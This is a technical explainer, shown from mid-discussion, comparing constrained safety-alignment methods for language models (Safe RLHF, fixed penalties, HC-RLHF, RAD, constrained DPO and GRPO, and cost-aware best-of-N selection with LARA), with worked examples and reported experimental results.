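In the training runs that Ji, Chen and colleagues describe, the model started over the cost limit and λ rose sharply. λ stayed high while unsafe responses became rarer, then fluctuated along with reward and cost, with cost staying near the limit. Reward and cost settled only in the last phase, as λ declined to zero.

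They also found that plain updates could make the model collapse. Ji, Chen and colleagues therefore put a ceiling on λ:

λ ← λ + α · (average cost − d), held between 0 and ν_max

Unlike the logarithmic rule, this one adds the same amount for the same excess whatever the size of λ, so λ can rise again quickly even after falling to zero. But if λ has a ceiling, ν_max, and the penalty there is too weak to bring the cost down, the policy will remain over the limit because λ cannot rise any further.

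Pandit and colleagues object to the moving λ altogether, partly because of this instability and partly because it guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training. They keep λ fixed but apply the penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise J_R(θ) − λ · max(J_C(θ), 0)

If average rewards can differ by at most 10 points and λ is 100, exceeding the cost limit by more than 0.1 would lose more in penalty than the policy could gain in reward. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. A larger λ tightens the bound. The proof applies to the best possible policy, which gradient training isn't guaranteed to find. The penalty also switches on and off abruptly at the limit, which could cause oscillations of its own when λ is large. In practice, a moderate λ was chosen by trial.

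Human evaluators compared the resulting model with the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. The new model won 677 comparisons on harmlessness, lost 455 and tied 40. It won 602 on helpfulness, lost 503 and tied 67. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, the team counted 106 safe responses from the new model and 22 from the Safe RLHF model. The human comparison is better evidence, because the team counted safe responses using the same cost model that had trained the new model. But even the human comparison can't show that the penalty was responsible, because the two models were also trained with different cost models.

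### Noise in the estimated cost

λ depends on an average over a small sample of responses. In the Safe RLHF settings, each processor handles 16 prompts with two responses each, 32 in all. Suppose the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the responses are independent, the average of 32 then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is large beside a limit of −3. Using more processors reduces the error, and so does the moving average. But a longer moving average also contains older responses, from before the latest policy updates, and so adds to the delay that causes oscillation.

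A larger sample doesn't help if the cost model is unreliable, and a good cost model seems to need more data than a good reward model. Ji, Chen and colleagues trained both on different amounts of image and text data. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly. The cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely better than chance, and gave 66.1% of responses a score with the correct sign. With 30,000 comparisons, the reward model improved only to 86.3%, while the cost model reached 80.4% on ranking and 89.7% on sign. If a developer stops collecting data when the reward model looks good, λ may respond mostly to noise.

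### Doing without some of the networks

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) object to the memory that Safe RLHF needs in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They count three large models that it trains (the reward model, the cost model and the final policy), leaving out the value critics. Their own method trains two and builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

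DPO relies on the fact that a trained policy implies a reward. If π₁ is the best policy for a reward R under the KL penalty, then R equals β · log(π₁/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when one compares two responses. Du and colleagues first train π₁ on helpfulness comparisons. For the final policy π they use the corresponding equation with cost included, rearranged as

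C = [R − β · log(π/π_ref) − constant] / λ

They obtain R from π₁ and substitute this expression for the cost in the Bradley–Terry formula. They can then train π directly on harmfulness comparisons, without a cost model. They report better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than several earlier methods achieve, but only comparable results to P-SACPO, an older method that also trains two models.

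Another approach, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps the scorers but drops the value critics. It samples a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and every token in the response gets that advantage. With a learned reward model and cost model, this would reduce the six networks to four.

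When a cost is added to GRPO, the algorithm can combine reward and cost before or after it divides by the standard deviation, a choice that does not arise in PPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order matters. Suppose the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 4 and the costs, which are either 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the algorithm combines them first with equal weights, cost has an eighth as much influence as reward on the final advantages. The shared divisor also changes whenever λ does, so raising the weight on one constraint alters the effective weight of the reward and of all the other constraints. If the algorithm standardises each separately and then combines them, their relative influence equals the ratio of the chosen weights.

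Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardisation does not preserve the original objective exactly. A single violation in a group of eight gets a standardised cost of 2.65, but when half the group violates the constraint, each violation gets only 1. If all eight violate it, the standard deviation is zero and there is no cost signal for that prompt, even though those violations are raising λ.

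The method was tested on simulated driving with Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel, with a target of 99% compliance for each constraint. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene with a serious violation.

| Method | Overall score, real scenes | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress along the route | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
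|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, fixed weights chosen from the starting model's behaviour | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, moving weights, combined first | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, moving weights, standardised first | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.516 |
| PPO with a moving λ and a value critic | 0.737 | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.536 |

Training with fixed weights made the model drive further but less safely, while both GRPO versions with moving weights improved on the starting model in real scenes. PPO kept a small lead on the harder synthetic scenes, so the value critic was of some use. None of the methods reached the 99% target for the drivable area. The algorithm aims for a limit during training, but the model can miss it on new scenes.

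A second experiment used school mathematics problems and rewarded short solutions, with constraints on correctness and format. With separate standardisation, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems using 257 tokens on average. When the algorithm combined the scores before standardising them, the average length fell to 120 tokens and accuracy fell to 73.1%. PPO solved 89.1% with 328 tokens. Both experiments used fixed rules to measure violations, so the results don't show how well the method works with a learned cost model that makes mistakes.

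### Images and robots

*Safe RLHF-V* stays closest to the original method, with learned reward and cost models, a moving λ and a ceiling. Ji, Chen and colleagues applied it to three models with about 7 billion parameters that read images and text. GPT-4o then compared each trained model with its starting point on five sets of prompts. Averaged over the five, the win rates were:

| Starting model | Safety | Helpfulness |
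|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no change, so all three models improved on both measures. The safety gains were smaller than safety training alone could achieve. On the researchers' own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a safety win rate of 57.9% with the constrained method and 95.7% when they trained it for safety only. The constrained method stops training for safety once the average cost is within the limit, so a stricter limit would presumably have given a win rate between the two.

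*SafeDojo* applies the same scheme to robots. A learned simulator predicts what will happen when the robot acts and estimates the reward and cost of each predicted sequence of actions. The method then standardises the two separately, as Girgis and colleagues do, and raises λ, the weight on cost, whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Errors in the simulator therefore affect λ just as errors in a text cost model do. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses GRPO for models that read images and text, but replaces the learned scorers with rules that check the model's responses.

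## What a limit on average cost leaves open, and other forms of the constraint

Dai and colleagues replaced their original condition, that every response have a cost of zero or less, with a limit on the average cost. They could lower that limit to make harmful responses rarer, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose a policy writes nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +15. The average is −0.3, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

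Lowering the limit doesn't necessarily remove the harmful response. If the nine safe responses drop to −5, the average becomes −3, and the policy meets the stricter limit with the harmful response unchanged. The limit also only loosely restricts the number of harmful responses. If safe responses can score as low as −12 and harmful ones score just above zero, nearly three quarters of the responses could be harmful at an average of −3.

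A limit on every response is hard to meet for a different reason. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so training can't reduce the chance of a harmful one to exactly zero. Pandit and colleagues also limit the average cost instead, because they expect a limit on every response to make training brittle by focusing it on the single worst violation. Some methods that steer a response during generation do aim to meet a limit with probability one.

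A middle course is to average only the amount by which each response exceeds the limit. In the example above, that average is 1.5, because the nine safe responses count as zero and can no longer offset the harmful one.

### A confidence bound on the average

During training, developers know only the average cost of a sample of responses, so a policy can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train the policy on the others, and then test it on the prompts they set aside. The test computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

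upper bound = sample average + t · s/√m

Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the upper bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

The bound accounts for sampling error but does not limit rare harm. In the example of one harmful response in ten, the costs have a standard deviation of 5.1. With 100 test responses in those proportions, the upper bound is about +0.36, so the policy fails at a limit of zero. With 4,000, the bound is about −0.20 and the same policy passes. This result is correct because the true average is below zero, but one response in ten is still harmful.

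To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF trains the policy under a stricter constraint:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d

K depends on the confidence level, the training batch size and the number of test prompts. The researchers inflate it because training checks the policy many times, and some checks will look good by chance. With their settings, 4,000 test prompts, a batch of 64 and a standard deviation of 10, K would be about 0.69, so the average cost would have to be −6.9 or lower to satisfy a limit of zero. The constraint also discourages widely spread costs, which should make extreme harm less common, but it penalises spread even when it comes from unusually low costs, which are harmless.

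Under the main theorem, a run of the procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The theorem holds if the test responses are independent, their average follows a normal distribution (a reasonable approximation for large samples), and users send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains. The researchers acknowledge that new attacks or changes in wording could weaken the guarantee.

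The normal approximation is least reliable when severe harm is rare. If one response in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test of 4,000 responses has about a 67% chance of containing none, in which case neither the average nor the standard deviation reflects the risk.

The probability is also taken over all runs of the procedure, not just those that return a policy. A run that returns "No Solution Found" counts as safe. If δ is 0.1 and every candidate policy is slightly over the limit, up to one run in ten could still return a policy, and every returned policy would be unsafe by the paper's definition.

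To check the guarantee, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with δ at 0.1 and a limit of zero. None of the runs returned an unsafe policy, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. However, every candidate passed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects bad policies.

A second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, compared HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the last two. This was a single trial, and HC-RLHF may have done better mainly because it aimed below the limit, which a developer could also do with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons and lost 29 on harmlessness, and won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness.

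The limit has a weaker basis in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because the HC-RLHF cost model learned only from rankings, which don't determine where zero falls. Adding the same constant to all of its scores would not change the rankings but could turn a pass into a failure.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between two cost distributions. The method sorts the costs of the policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the reference model, and compares the two lists position by position. If the policy's cost is no higher at any position, the relation is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it guarantees that the policy is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost.

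For example, suppose all ten of the reference model's responses have a cost of +1, while the new policy has nine responses at −2 and one at +15. The new policy's average cost is lower, but its worst response is much worse than the reference model's, so its costs are not stochastically smaller.

Few pairs of policies satisfy such a strict condition, so the training method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a looser one:

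∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at position q in the sorted list, where q runs from 0 (the lowest cost) to 1 (the highest). The weight w(q) determines how much each position counts, and κ is the improvement required.

The looser condition counts improvements but ignores positions where the policy got worse. With equal weights, the nine improved responses in the example contribute 2.7 and the worsened one contributes nothing. The policy would pass at κ = 2, although its average cost fell by only 1.3 points and its worst cost rose by 14. A plain requirement that the average fall by two points would have rejected it. The paper's formal result guarantees an improvement of κ only if no position gets worse. The researchers report that such worsening typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

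Putting more weight on the high-cost end of the list helps. If w puts weight only on the worst tenth of responses, the improvement in the example is zero and the policy fails for any positive κ. The average over a chosen worst fraction of responses is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Other weightings increase smoothly towards the worst responses, and equal weights give the ordinary average.

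During training, RAD estimates the sorted costs from samples. Because the comparison has sharp corners, RAD replaces it with a smoothed version from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. RAD uses the smoothed version to calculate how much the comparison would improve if the cost at each position fell slightly. A response earns extra reward for each position whose cost is equal to or higher than its own, in proportion to the improvement calculated for that position. A multiplier λ, which changes during training, sets the weight of this extra reward relative to helpfulness.

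The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and κ = 10. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 for comparison. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe. GPT-4o-mini also compared each RAD model's responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used for training or model selection. The table shows how often it judged the RAD model's response less or more harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

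| Model | Scored safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from the extra weight on the worst responses. The CVaR model had the highest share of safe scores, but its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between training runs. It also lost to Safe RLHF more often on helpfulness, by the reward model's scores. The model with power weights had a clearer lead and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

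The CVaR model also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though more of its responses scored as safe. A developer choosing between the two by average cost would have picked Safe RLHF, which gave more responses that the cost model scored as harmful.

Because RAD compares two policies under the same cost model, adding a constant to every cost doesn't affect the constraint. But the constraint depends on the reference model, so if that model often gives harmful answers, a policy can improve on it and still be unsafe.

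### A fixed penalty in place of a learned λ

Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty instead of a moving λ, but it also depends on the average cost. Nine responses at −2 and one at +15 average −0.3, so the penalty is zero and the method leaves the same gap as Safe RLHF. They prove that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε.

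The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, two policies' average rewards can differ by up to 2R_max, so λ has to be twice as large. The corrected bound is loose at practical values of λ. If rewards run from −10 to 10 and λ is 30, it allows a policy to exceed the limit by 0.67. The cost model's scores run from 0 to 1, with harmful responses above 0.5, so no policy could exceed a limit of 0.5 by more than 0.5.

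A higher λ can reduce helpfulness. When the researchers fixed λ at 30, all the responses they plotted scored as safe, but many of them had low rewards. When they let λ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the cost model, the team changed them one at a time, with human evaluators judging the responses:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
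|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Moving λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 points, and the new cost model alone raised it by 11.3. Together they raised it by 29.6 points, far more than the sum of the two. This may be because the Safe RLHF cost model scored most safe responses as harmful in the team's tests. If its average score rarely fell below the limit, the penalty would have stayed on throughout training and acted like an ordinary fixed weight. The team drew the prompts from its own evaluation set, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

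### Preference optimisation without reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues add a cost limit to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, constrained DPO, still needs trained reward and cost models. For a given λ, the algorithm scores both responses in each pair by reward minus λ times cost. It then samples a new winner for the pair using the Bradley–Terry probability.

In the pair of answers from the previous section, the harmful one has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and the safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. When λ is 0.4, their combined scores are 4.4 and 2.2, so the harmful answer is preferred with a probability of 90%. When λ is 1, the safe answer scores two points higher and is preferred with a probability of 88%.

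The algorithm runs DPO on the relabelled pairs, measures the new model's average cost, adjusts λ and repeats. At the end, it returns the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit. In theory, each round of DPO finds the best policy for its λ, but only if the relabelled dataset is large enough to recover the combined score exactly. The experiment used 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails and needed only one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

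Two of the resulting models met the limit of zero on average cost. With λ at 1, the average reward was 2.90 and the average cost was −9.47, with a reported spread of ±12.41. With λ at 0.4, the reward was 4.26 and the cost was −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70. The researchers call the second model the best because it has the higher reward and still meets the limit. If the spreads are standard deviations and the costs are normally distributed, about 49% of its responses scored as harmful, compared with about 22% for the other model. The costs may not be normally distributed, but with an average so close to zero and so wide a spread, many of the second model's responses could still have scored as harmful.

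Both models had higher average rewards than the first-round Safe RLHF model, which scored 0.39. However, constrained DPO started from Llama-2-7B and the Safe RLHF model from the older Alpaca-7B, so the difference doesn't come from the training method alone.

The primal-dual DPO method of Du, Kong and Srikant needs neither a separate reward model nor a cost model. But its final policy depends on the reward implied by an earlier language model, so any errors in that model carry over.

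*SafeDPO* (2025) also needs no trained scorer, and it starts from the original limit on every response. It takes pairs ranked for helpfulness and swaps the ranking when the preferred response is labelled harmful and the other safe. An adjustable margin can strengthen the preference for safe responses over harmful ones. Because the limit isn't on average cost, a very safe response can't make up for a harmful one. But training on a finite set of pairs can't ensure that every new response will be safe.

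### What the guarantees refer to

All of these guarantees depend on the scores or labels that define harm. HC-RLHF bounds the average of the cost model's scores. If the cost model wrongly gives a low score, such as −3, to a kind of harmful response, a larger test sample makes the bound on that average more precise but doesn't correct the error. RAD lowers the worst scores, so it doesn't address harmful responses that wrongly score low. The fixed penalty doesn't address them either.

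SafeDPO avoids a scorer's errors but depends directly on the annotators' labels, and the BeaverTails annotators disagreed on nearly one safety label in five. Even when annotators agree, they can miss a harm that the annotation guidelines leave out.

Pandit and colleagues directly measured how much harm their cost model missed. They generated 1,000 responses with the language model they had trained under the fixed penalty, and their cost model classified 898 as safe. Human experts judged 56 of those, or 6.2%, to be unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 230 of the same 1,000 responses as safe, and the experts judged 13 of those, or 5.7%, to be unsafe. The same language model could therefore meet a safety limit under one cost model and fail to meet it under the other.

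## Choosing among finished responses by reward and cost

Reward and cost models can also improve a policy's answers without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N complete responses to a prompt, the models score each one, and the user sees only the one selected. When only a reward model is used, this is the response with the highest reward. The developer has to decide how to combine the two scores if a cost model is used as well.

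One way to choose among N finished responses is to reject every response whose cost exceeds a limit and return the highest-reward response that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a version of this method that declines to answer if every response is rejected. The alternative is to rank all N responses by reward minus λ times cost, the combined score that Safe RLHF uses in training.

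### Rejection and weighting on one example

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a risky question:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| D (a flat refusal) | 0.2 | −3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

A is selected at λ = 0, C at λ = 0.6, and the refusal at λ = 2. Rejection with a limit of zero removes A and B, then returns C because its reward is higher than D's.

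C ranks first in the weighted ranking only when λ is between 0.5 and 0.65. A ranks first below that range, D ranks first above it, and B never does. Moving from C to B gains 0.7 points of reward for 1.5 points of cost, and moving from B to A gains another 0.8 for the same increase in cost, so any λ low enough to rank B above C also ranks A above B. Rejection, however, returns B at any cost limit from 0.5 up to just under 2.0.

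Weighting also allows a high reward to offset harm. A fifth response with a reward of 8 and a cost of 3 would score 6.2 at λ = 0.6, higher than the other four, even though C and D are safe. Rejection would discard this fifth response. Weighting also favours lower costs among responses that are already safe, so the refusal scores higher than C at λ = 2.

However, rejection depends on the cost model's zero point. If the model scored every response 1.5 points too high, C's cost would be +0.5, and rejection would return the refusal. The weighted ranking would stay the same, because every weighted score would drop by 1.5λ. Such errors seem to occur, since the Safe RLHF cost model rejected most of the safe responses in tests by Pandit and colleagues.

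### A penalty only above the limit

Pandit and colleagues use a form between the two, in which cost counts only when it exceeds the limit d:

score = reward − λ · max(cost − d, 0)

When d is zero, the system selects A if λ is below 0.53, B if λ is between 0.53 and 1.4, and C if λ is higher. It never selects the refusal, because C also has no penalty and has a higher reward. A large λ therefore works much like rejection, except that the system always returns something. The same team applies the penalty to the average cost in training, but here it applies to each response, so safe responses can't offset a harmful one.

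They also extend their training guarantee to single answers, claiming that the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε if at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is at least R_max/ε. The proof has the same gap as the training proof, so λ must again be twice as large. For example, with R_max at 10 and λ at 100, the excess should be at most 0.1. But a harmful response with a reward of 10 and an excess of 0.15 scores −5 and beats a safe refusal with a reward of −10.

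To test the method, the team drew 80 prompts at random, generated ten responses to each, and had a human expert judge the responses the method chose. When the responses came from the team's own model, 76 of the chosen ones were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful. When they came from the Safe RLHF model, 49 were safe, 76 were helpful and 44 were both.

The shares of safe winners, 95% and 61%, are close to the 93.6% and 64.0% the team found for single responses in its comparison of training methods. The comparison is rough, because the prompts probably differed and 80 is a small sample, but it gives little evidence that choosing from ten candidates made either model's output safer. The Safe RLHF model may have produced few safe candidates, or the scorers may have failed to identify them.

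### How LARA turns a cost limit into λ

A developer who prefers the weighted score needs a value for λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, calculates one from a limit on average cost. Its method, LARA, starts from the same problem as Safe RLHF, with β as the weight on the KL penalty and d as the limit on average cost.

For a fixed λ, write s for the combined score R − λC. Let Z be the average of exp(s/β) over the reference model's responses to a prompt, and let π_λ be the policy that gives each response the probability π_ref · exp(s/β)/Z. This is the tilted distribution, which shifts probability towards responses with high scores. For any policy π, rearranging the definitions gives

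E_π[s] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π_λ)

The left side is what the developer wants to maximise at this λ. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum is therefore β · log Z, and the policy that reaches it is π_λ. Averaging over prompts and adding λd, the term that accounts for the limit, gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β)] + λd

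The only policy in this formula is the frozen reference model. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, π_λ solves the original problem at the value of λ that minimises g. The developer can therefore minimise g over a single number, λ, instead of searching over every possible language model.

The slope of the curve shows where that point is:

g′(λ) = d − (average cost under π_λ)

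g″(λ) = (average variance of cost under π_λ)/β

The variance in the second formula measures how much costs vary among responses to the same prompt. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never decreases as λ rises, which means the average cost never increases. Raising λ moves probability from higher-cost responses to lower-cost ones. If all responses to a prompt have the same cost, changing λ doesn't affect their probabilities.

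In the example above, suppose the reference model is equally likely to write each of the four responses and β is 1. The average cost under the tilted distribution is 1.05 at λ = 0, −0.53 at λ = 0.6 and −2.85 at λ = 2. A cost limit of zero corresponds to a λ of about 0.44, where the average cost reaches zero.

### The search on calibration prompts

The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find λ. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training data, generated 20 responses to each, and scored all 40,000 responses with both scorers. For a trial value of λ, the algorithm weights each response by exp(s/β), computes the weighted average cost for each prompt, and averages these costs over all the prompts. If the result is above the limit, λ must be higher, so the algorithm discards the lower half of the search interval. Otherwise it discards the upper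 half. Twenty steps narrow an interval from 0 to 20 to a width of about 0.00002. If the average cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, λ stays at zero.

The search generates no new text because it reuses the same 40,000 scores for every trial value. The researchers repeated it on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration prompts in about two minutes and used the 97.5th percentile of the results, a deliberately high value. A developer who wants a stricter limit only has to rerun the search, whereas Safe RLHF would need new training. The search also avoids oscillation, because the model whose cost λ controls does not change.

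A theorem in the paper bounds the difference between the estimated λ and the correct one. It makes the following assumptions:

- All rewards and costs lie within fixed bounds.
- The calibration prompts are independent draws from the same mix of prompts that users will send, and the responses are independent draws from the reference model.
- The correct λ is unique and lies strictly inside the search interval, so it is neither zero nor the maximum.
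- The curve g bends by at least some minimum amount throughout the interval, which requires the costs of responses to the same prompt to vary.

The bound shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but it is far too loose to support the researchers' settings. Even with mild values (rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1, and β at 1), the part of the bound that comes from having only 2,000 prompts allows an error of about 0.21 in average cost at 95% confidence. The part that comes from having only 20 responses per prompt allows an error of about 346, although the average cost can't be wrong by more than 2. Reducing this second part to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt, and a smaller β would make it much larger. The theorem shows that the estimate eventually approaches the right value, but experiments are needed to determine whether 20 responses are enough.

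### From the tilted distribution to best-of-N

The calibrated λ is an exact solution only for the tilted distribution, although the paper describes it as exact when the scores are used for best-of-N. During calibration, the algorithm computes the average cost of a response drawn from the 20 with probability proportional to exp(s/β), whereas best-of-N always returns the response with the highest score.

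In the example, with λ = 0.44 and β = 1, the lottery picks A 31% of the time and has an average cost of about zero, while best-of-N at the same λ always picks A, at a cost of 2.0. Over thousands of prompts, such differences partly cancel, because best-of-N will pick a low-cost response on some prompts where the lottery sometimes picks a high-cost one. They also shrink as β approaches zero, because the lottery then almost always picks the top-scoring response.

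*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two distributions directly. Let F(s) be the share of the reference model's responses that score s or less. If ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response by

N · F(s)^(N − 1)

while tilting multiplies it by exp(s/β)/Z. With N at 20, the best possible response becomes 20 times as likely and a median one becomes about 26,000 times less likely, whatever the size of the gap between their scores. Tilting depends on the size of the gap. The two formulas agree for every response only if the distance of a score below the maximum follows an exponential distribution with a mean of β(N − 1), and nothing makes real scores follow that pattern.

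Best-of-N also has no β, so N alone determines how far selection moves from the reference model. When no two responses tie in reward, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, about 2.05 for N = 20 and 4.55 for N = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a lower estimate that accounts for how likely the reference model was to write the chosen response, which matters when the model often gives the same response.

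*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) supports the approximation with a proof that best-of-N comes close to the best policy under a KL limit as responses get longer. The proof uses a simplified model of text, and N has to grow exponentially with length. At a rate of 0.1 per token, a 300-token response would need about ten trillion samples. The paper also reports a close match at modest lengths and values of N, but in an example with only three possible symbols.

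*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds that, for a fixed number of samples, ordinary best-of-N does not reliably approximate the tilted distribution. In the paper's example, it came close only at around 50 samples. The paper proposes choosing the response by weighted lottery instead, which makes the KL divergence from the tilted distribution fall in proportion to 1/n. With LARA, this would mean selecting responses by the same rule that the calibration assumes. The drawback is that the system would sometimes return a lower-scoring and possibly more harmful response.

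### Results on Llama and Qwen

The LARA experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small models that the researchers first trained to follow instructions. They trained the reward model and the cost model on BeaverTails rankings and set N at 20. To see whether the calibrated λ kept best-of-N within the limit, they varied the limit for Llama:

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost of best-of-20 |
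|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Out of reach |

The average cost met every achievable limit. For limits from −3.50 to −4.25, it was about 0.13 points below the limit. Choosing a high percentile for λ would produce a margin like this, and so could replacing random selection with a strict ranking. The approximation therefore caused no visible harm in this experiment. For both models, lowering λ below its calibrated value pushed the average cost over the limit, while raising it kept the cost within the limit but reduced the average reward. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

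The table also shows that choosing among these candidates can lower the average cost only slightly. At λ = 0, the reward model alone chooses the winner, and the average cost is −3.50. At λ = 17.37, the reward has almost no influence, and the average cost is only about one point lower. A developer who needs an average cost of −5 has to generate more candidates or train the model.

For the main comparison, the limit was −4 for Llama, which gave a λ of 0.6, and +0.8 for Qwen, which gave a λ of 2.0. The researchers chose a looser limit for Qwen because its average cost started out higher. But they trained the cost models on rankings alone, so zero is arbitrary and we can't tell from either limit whether the average response was safe.

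The researchers then compared the methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, using the unified reward model and cost model from Dai and colleagues as graders. Neither grader had taken part in training or selection. For Llama, the results were as follows:

- Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.
- Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 was the best of the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless.
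- Best-of-20 with λ at zero gave highly harmful responses, while raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for a small gain in harmlessness.
- Token-level methods, which use scores to steer each word as the model writes, produced less harmful responses but were less helpful than the starting model.

When GPT-4o-mini served as a second grader, the results hardly differed between values of λ. The comparison is also uneven, because best-of-N generated 20 responses to each prompt, while Safe RLHF and SafeDPO needed only one. The researchers wrote their own versions of SafeDPO and one token-level method because neither had public code. Still, the ranking suggests that selecting among responses can provide much of the benefit of training when a developer can't change the model.

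### When every candidate is harmful

Selection can return a safe response only if the policy generated one. If 90% of a policy's responses to a prompt are harmful, the chance that all 20 candidates are harmful is about 12%. If A and B were the only candidates in the earlier example, the weighted score at λ = 0.6 and the penalty that Pandit and colleagues use would both return B, which is harmful, and rejection would return nothing. The guarantee that Pandit and colleagues give doesn't apply because no candidate is within the limit.

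Wachi and colleagues measured how often this happens with 714 prompts from three sets of harmful requests. They generated 256 responses to each prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one version of the experiment, the filter was ShieldGemma-2B, a small safety classifier from Google. The system declined to answer 14.24% of the time with a single response per prompt and 1.26% of the time with 256.

If every prompt had the same 14.24% chance of rejection, three independent responses would have reduced the refusal rate to 0.3%. The 1.26% that remained at N = 256 represents nine prompts for which the filter rejected every response. Generating more candidates for such prompts mostly wastes computation. A lower refusal rate is also not necessarily an improvement, because a larger N creates more chances for a harmful response to pass the filter and be selected.

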